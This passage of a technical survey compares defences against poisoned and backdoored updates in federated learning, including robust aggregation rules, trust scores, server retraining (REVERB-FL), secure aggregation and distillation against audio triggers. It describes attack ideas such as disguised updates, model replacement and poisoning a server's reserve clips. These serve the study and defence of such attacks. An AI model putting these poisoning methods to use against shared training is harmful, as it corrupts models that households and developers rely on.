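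These limits apply to the devices in one round, which the server usually picks at random. If 20 of 100 devices are hostile and the server picks ten, at least half of those ten will be hostile about once in 40 rounds. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) had every device take part in every round to avoid this. "Byzantine" devices are ones that may send anything at all. A product with a million phones cannot include every device in every round, but a hostile majority would be very unlikely at the realistic attacker shares discussed earlier.

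The developer also has to guess the number of hostile devices. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what a wrong guess costs. They measure a rule $A$ by the distance between its output and the average $\bar{x}_S$ of the honest updates $S$:

$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2, \qquad \kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

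Here $\hat f$ is the number of hostile devices that the rule can withstand and $f$ is the true number. If $\hat f$ is smaller than $f$, the bound may not hold, and an attacker can make the error arbitrarily large. If $\hat f$ is too large, the result gets worse even when nobody attacks. With 50 honest devices, a rule designed to withstand 5 hostile ones has κ of at least 5/45, or 0.11, while a rule designed to withstand 20 has κ of at least 20/30, or 0.67. These values describe the worst case, and a real training run may do better.

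The sum in the inequality is the spread of the honest updates. If all honest devices sent the same update, a robust rule would make no error. The possible error grows as their data differ more, and recordings from different homes and streets differ a great deal.

### Updates that hide inside the honest range

Robust rules cannot easily remove the disguised updates described earlier, which stay within the range of honest ones. As long as hostile devices are in the minority, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so the spread of the honest values limits how far an attacker can shift each weight. Suppose three honest devices send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If two hostile devices both send 0.9, the median falls from 1.0 to 0.9. If the honest devices hold different kinds of recordings and send 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0, two hostile values of 0.2 pull the median from 1.0 to 0.2, and the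 server cannot tell from the five values that any of them are hostile.

The April 2026 attack by Mouri and colleagues is a strong test of this weakness. Each hostile device shifts an honest update by a distance typical of normal training. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the shared model lost when 20 percent of devices were hostile. All three datasets consist of images. The last row uses trust scores based on a small clean dataset, and the next part explains these scores.

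| Rule | Handwritten digits | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 55.3 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 19.0 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.9 | 21.9 |
| Trust scores | 7.4 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that the attack breaks every rule except trust scores. That conclusion is fair for a product, since few owners would keep a device that had become 12 points less accurate. The rules still prevented most of the damage on digits, where plain averaging left the model near chance. Without any attack, however, the rules lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.5 percent with plain averaging to 82.4 percent with the median and 80.4 percent with the trimmed mean. The devices in these three tests held similar data, which favours the rules.

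Li, Ngai and Voigt tested eight aggregation rules under five attacks. All eight rules did much worse when data were unevenly distributed across devices (non-IID), and some failed even with no hostile device present. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tested defences against backdoors in non-IID image data. Most of the older defences worked when 10 percent of devices were hostile but became unreliable above that. The best of them, a spectral method, held up to 20 percent, but at 30 percent the backdoor worked on 54.6 percent of triggered inputs. The paper's own detector kept the backdoor's success rate to 1.8 percent on average for hostile shares from 10 to 40 percent.

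Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, tried to make existing rules more robust by reducing the variation among updates. Their server finds the update farthest from the extremes, adds several copies of it to the set, and then takes the median or trimmed mean. They report that this method outperformed ten other rules across 12 attacks and six datasets.

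In the five-sensor example, the server would copy the update of 1.1 whether the fifth value was 50 or 3.0. The copies suppress the gunshot sensor's update even more than the plain median does. Fang and colleagues' threat model is also hard to accept. It assumes the attacker knows the rule and every device's update but not the added copies, yet such an attacker could calculate which update the server will copy.

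Norm clipping shortens long updates instead of excluding them, but the evidence for it is mixed. It slows model replacement, and the survey *Federated Learning* (2021) lists it as one of two main defences against backdoors. The other is a little random noise added for privacy, which lowers accuracy. *FedDefender* (2023) reports that, with 20 devices training on clothing pictures, clipping gave no protection against a backdoor and made the shared model less accurate. The lack of protection is puzzling, because in the same study a hostile device could not plant the backdoor without enlarging its update, so a limit near the normal length should have stopped it. The limit may have been too loose to stop the hostile device and still too tight for some honest ones.

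### Trust scores from a small clean dataset

A server that holds some recordings it trusts can train on them in each round and get its own update, $g_0$. In FLTrust, the best-known rule of this kind, each device's update $g_i$ receives a trust score

$$T_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right),$$

which is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles or opposed. The server shortens or lengthens every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by their scores. An update 100 times too long therefore gains nothing from its length, and the rule does not need an honest majority. It fails if the clean recordings are bad, whatever the devices send.

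Suppose the first of two weights mainly affects traffic sounds and the second mainly affects gunshots. If the server's recordings contain only traffic, $g_0$ might be (1, 0). A sensor that sends (1, 0.1) then scores 0.995, while an attacker who sends (−1, 0) and a sensor that records gunfire and sends (0, 3) both score 0. If the clean recordings include gunshots and $g_0$ is (1, 1), the gunshot sensor scores 0.71, so the developer has to think of every rare sound in advance.

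Disguised updates keep part of their influence even under FLTrust. The hostile updates in Mouri and colleagues' work differ only slightly from honest ones, so they can earn positive scores. Li, Wan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shielding Federated Learning* that FLTrust never identifies the hostile devices, which keep taking part.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, turn unusual updates towards the reference $r$ instead of discarding them:

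$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\, g_i + \lambda_i \frac{\|g_i\|}{\|r\|}\, r, \qquad \lambda_i = c\left(1 - \frac{\langle g_i, r\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|r\|}\right)$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the rule pulls each update toward the reference $r$. This basic form is for devices that differ but are not malicious. The form meant for attacks takes $r$ from a small vetted dataset and also rescales the updates. In the basic form, with $r$ = (1, 0) and $c$ = 0.5, the gunshot sensor's update (0, 3) becomes (1.5, 1.5), keeping half of its change to the gunshot weight. The attacker's (−1, 0) becomes (1, 0), which is harmless. But an attacker who sent (0, −3) would also keep half of that change, because the reference contains no information about gunshots. Xiao and colleagues tested their rule on three image collections.

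Researchers disagree about whether a server should hold clean data. Li, Wan and colleagues think such data are easy to obtain, because a developer can use public collections, label some examples or ask for volunteers, and their rule needs fewer than ten examples. Fang and colleagues object that the server's operator cannot know what the devices' data look like, and that holding such data may infringe privacy. Mouri and colleagues, whose attack did the least damage against trust scores, also think that holding the dataset breaches the principle behind federated learning.

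How easily the server can find suitable public recordings depends on the task. For keyword spotting, it can use public recordings of the commands, although an attacker may have poisoned them. Recordings that match a street sensor's microphone, mounting and traffic are harder to find in public datasets.

### Retraining after every round

REVERB-FL (Peechara and Sahay, December 2025) relies entirely on clean recordings for its defence. The server uses plain averaging, then retrains the averaged model on a reserve set of trusted clips. Peechara and Sahay tested it on sound against the attack from the previous section, in which half of the eight or ten devices perturb their spectrograms but keep the true labels.

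Before training starts, the server takes about 5 percent of the clips in each class, sampled across all the devices, and the devices delete their copies. The server trains the model on this reserve set for three passes. After averaging in each round, it trains for one more pass over the set, in batches of 32 clips, and sends the resulting model to the devices. In the adversarial versions, the server also trains on a perturbed copy of every reserve clip with its true label, as in adversarial training. It makes these copies with FGSM, PGD, random noise or all three, and the devices do no extra work.

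Peechara and Sahay compared this with three defences that filter updates, none designed for audio. USD-FL looks for devices whose models produce unusual label scores. Deep SVDD trains a small network on trusted models to recognise normal weights. UDFed combines added noise with two tests for hostile updates. The table shows accuracy on spoken digits when the hostile devices used FGSM, averaged over ten splits of the data.

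| Defence | Similar data on each device | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 82.1% | 79.9% |
| USD-FL | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| UDFed | 83.7% | 79.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 93.1% | 89.5% |
| Retraining on clean clips | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Retraining with all three kinds of perturbed clips | 96.4% | 96.3% |

Clean retraining accounts for essentially the whole gain. The perturbed clips added 0.1 points with similar data and nothing with non-IID data, and results varied by about half a point between splits.

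Urban sounds are harder to classify, and the perturbed clips sometimes affected the results on them. Peechara and Sahay state that repeated tests on other data agreed with the digit results, but the figures below come from the main experiment and are not averaged over splits. All columns except the last are for devices with similar data.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Random noise | Mixed attacks | PGD, non-IID |
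|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 55.2% | 53.6% | 63.4% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Deep SVDD | 69.4% | 60.1% | 62.3% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| Clean retraining | 71.7% | 67.5% | 60.6% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 59.0% |
| Retraining with PGD clips | 71.8% | 68.6% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| Retraining with all three | 69.6% | 64.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 62.4% |

Under PGD, clean retraining raised accuracy from 53.6 to 60.6 percent, below Deep SVDD's 62.3. Adding PGD clips gained another 7.4 points, but only about one point under FGSM and mixed attacks. Peechara and Sahay report an improvement of 10 to 15 percent under PGD on non-IID urban sounds, but the best result, 63.9 percent, is 5.6 points above plain averaging. The 10 to 15 percent figure fits only a comparison with the weaker filters.

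Their mathematical argument explains why retraining helps. Under simplifying assumptions, the model's remaining error after a round is at most $q$ times the error before it, plus a constant that includes the attackers' effect:

$$q = (1-\mu\gamma_g)(1-\mu\gamma_r)^r$$

Here $\gamma_g$ and $\gamma_r$ are the step sizes of the devices' training and the server's retraining, μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum, and $r$ is the number of retraining steps. If $\mu\gamma_r$ were 0.01, 47 steps would reduce the last factor, and with it the attackers' contribution, to 62% of what they would be without retraining. The proof assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not have, so it describes a tendency and cannot predict accuracy. It also assumes that each hostile device can bias its training only by a limited amount.

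### Weak points in the REVERB-FL tests

The devices may contribute little to the digit result. AudioMNIST has 30,000 recordings of spoken digits, so the reserve set holds up to 1,500 clips and one pass takes up to 47 steps. Each device takes only ten steps per round, so over 60 rounds the server trains on its own clips far more than any one device trains on its data. Retraining also raised accuracy from 94.4 to 97.4 percent when nobody attacked. Training a model on the reserve set alone would show whether the devices are needed. If it reached 96 percent on spoken digits, the developer could ignore the devices and their attackers. Urban sounds are a fairer test, because 5 percent of that collection is fewer than 440 clips.

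The comparison leaves out the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, which a developer would probably try first. Five of the ten devices were hostile and six were picked per round, so at least half of those picked would be hostile in about three rounds out of four, and these rules would not be guaranteed to work. They might still have worked, because the hostile devices trained normally on slightly altered clips and did not send extreme values. A test with one or two hostile devices in ten would have been more informative and closer to what an attacker could achieve.

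For non-IID digits under FGSM, the undefended model scored 79.9 percent in the ten-split test and 94.2 percent in the main experiment. The gap is about four standard deviations, too large for an unlucky split to explain. Because the baselines differ, clean retraining gained 16 points in the ten-split test but less than 3 in the main experiment. When clients had similar data, the undefended results were consistent, at 82.1 and 84.9 percent.

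No attacker in the study knew about the defence. Peechara and Sahay found that retraining with FGSM clips also worked against PGD, which is some evidence that the defence could hold against an attacker who did know, but changing the attack method is a much weaker test than designing an attack around the reserve set. An attacker who writes the update directly could do far more. The server still uses plain averaging, so one enlarged update could replace the model, and a single pass over a few hundred clips might not restore it. The team also did not test backdoors. Fine-tuning on 10 percent of the clean clips did not remove the timbre triggers described earlier, and the reserve set is half that size.

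The reserve set may be the easiest target, because the server collects it from the devices, half of which are hostile. In the experiments the attackers waited until training began, so the reserve clips were clean. A real attacker could submit mislabelled or triggered clips at the start, and the server would then train on them in every round. Peechara and Sahay acknowledge that they assume a clean set and suggest checking it beforehand. A person can listen to 440 urban sounds in an hour or so, but these are recordings from strangers' homes, and federated learning was supposed to keep them private.

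### When the server sees only the total

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server by masking them. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose device A wants to send 0.9, B 1.0 and C 50. A adds 7.3 and B subtracts it, B adds 4.0 and C subtracts it, and C adds 2.1 and A subtracts it. The server receives 6.1, −2.3 and 48.1. These add up to 51.9, as the original numbers do, but the server can't tell from any of them what its sender computed. Real systems do this for every weight, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed maximum so that the masked numbers look completely random.

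Showing the server only the total of the updates protects households, because a model update can leak information about the recordings used to compute it. It also disables most of the defences above, because the server cannot find a median, measure distances between updates or compute trust scores from a total, nor can it tell that C sent 50.

Devices could clip their own updates, but a hostile device would skip this step. Cryptographers have proposed that each device prove it has respected the limit. The device sends a commitment, which hides its update and prevents the device from changing it later, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. Some types of commitment can be added together without revealing the individual updates, so the server can also check that the masked total matches the commitments. The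 server excludes any device whose proof fails from that round.

Proofs of an update's size stop model replacement in a single round, but they guarantee nothing else about the update. A disguised update passes because it is no larger than an honest one. The server also has to set the size limit without seeing how large honest updates are, and the gunshot sensor's update may be the first to exceed it. Each device has to compute its own proofs, so the weakest computers in the system do much of the computation. A keyword spotter with 27,000 weights requires much less of it than a network with millions.

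The server can divide the devices into groups, receive only the total of each group's model updates, and take the median of the group averages. If 100 devices are split into ten groups, five hostile devices in different groups corrupt half of the averages. The median can therefore fail when only 5 percent of devices are hostile, compared with 50 percent for a median taken over individual devices. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers but give each household less privacy.

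Retraining at the server needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation, which hides each device's update from the server. REVERB-FL gives up some of that privacy when it collects its reserve clips, because it uploads raw recordings to the server. A developer could record the reserve set in a studio instead, but those clips would sound less like recordings from customers' homes.

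### Distillation against audio triggers

Some defences do not change how the server averages updates, and instead look for triggers on the device. In 2023, Chen, Ke and colleagues proposed one for federated speech recognition, the Knowledge Distillation Defense Framework. According to the survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), each device uses distillation to train a second network, the validation model, which identifies suspicious clips. The framework then cancels the features that appear to belong to the trigger, so the classifier can still label the rest of the sound. The server does not have to inspect each device's update, and no recording leaves the device.

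The validation model would be useful if it learned ordinary speech from the shared model without learning the backdoor. This is plausible because a device's own clips rarely contain the trigger, so the shared model has few chances to pass the backdoor on. The method suits triggers such as a short tone or chime, which occupy a limited part of the clip. It would probably do worse against room echo or a changed voice, where the trigger runs through the whole signal and cancelling it would damage the word. Peechara and Sahay also note that the method does not address perturbed training clips, which contain no trigger.

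A phone can easily store two keyword spotters, but a second network may not fit on the smallest boards, and here the device must also train it.

*RIFLE* (2026) describes distillation used in the other direction, to change what devices send. Instead of weights or gradients, devices share logits, the raw scores their models give to each label, and these teach a larger network than the devices could train themselves. This removes the simplest form of model replacement, since nobody uploads weights. A hostile device can still send false scores, so the system checks each contribution with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

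$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose the reference $q$ gives "stop" 80 percent and "go" 20 percent. A device that reports 90 and 10 percent has a divergence of 0.04, and one that reports 5 and 95 percent has a divergence of 1.34. An honest device with unusual recordings could also have a high divergence, so the gunshot problem can occur here too. The networks trained this way, VGG-19 and ResNet18, come from image recognition.

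A server with trusted clips could also try to repair a finished model. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) proposes fine-tuning with an added penalty on gradients, which it describes as the first repair method designed for audio models with backdoors. Earlier repair methods came from image research, and the usual one, pruning followed by fine-tuning, failed against most audio triggers. *SpeechGuard* (July 2026) still described defences built for speech recognition as a gap.
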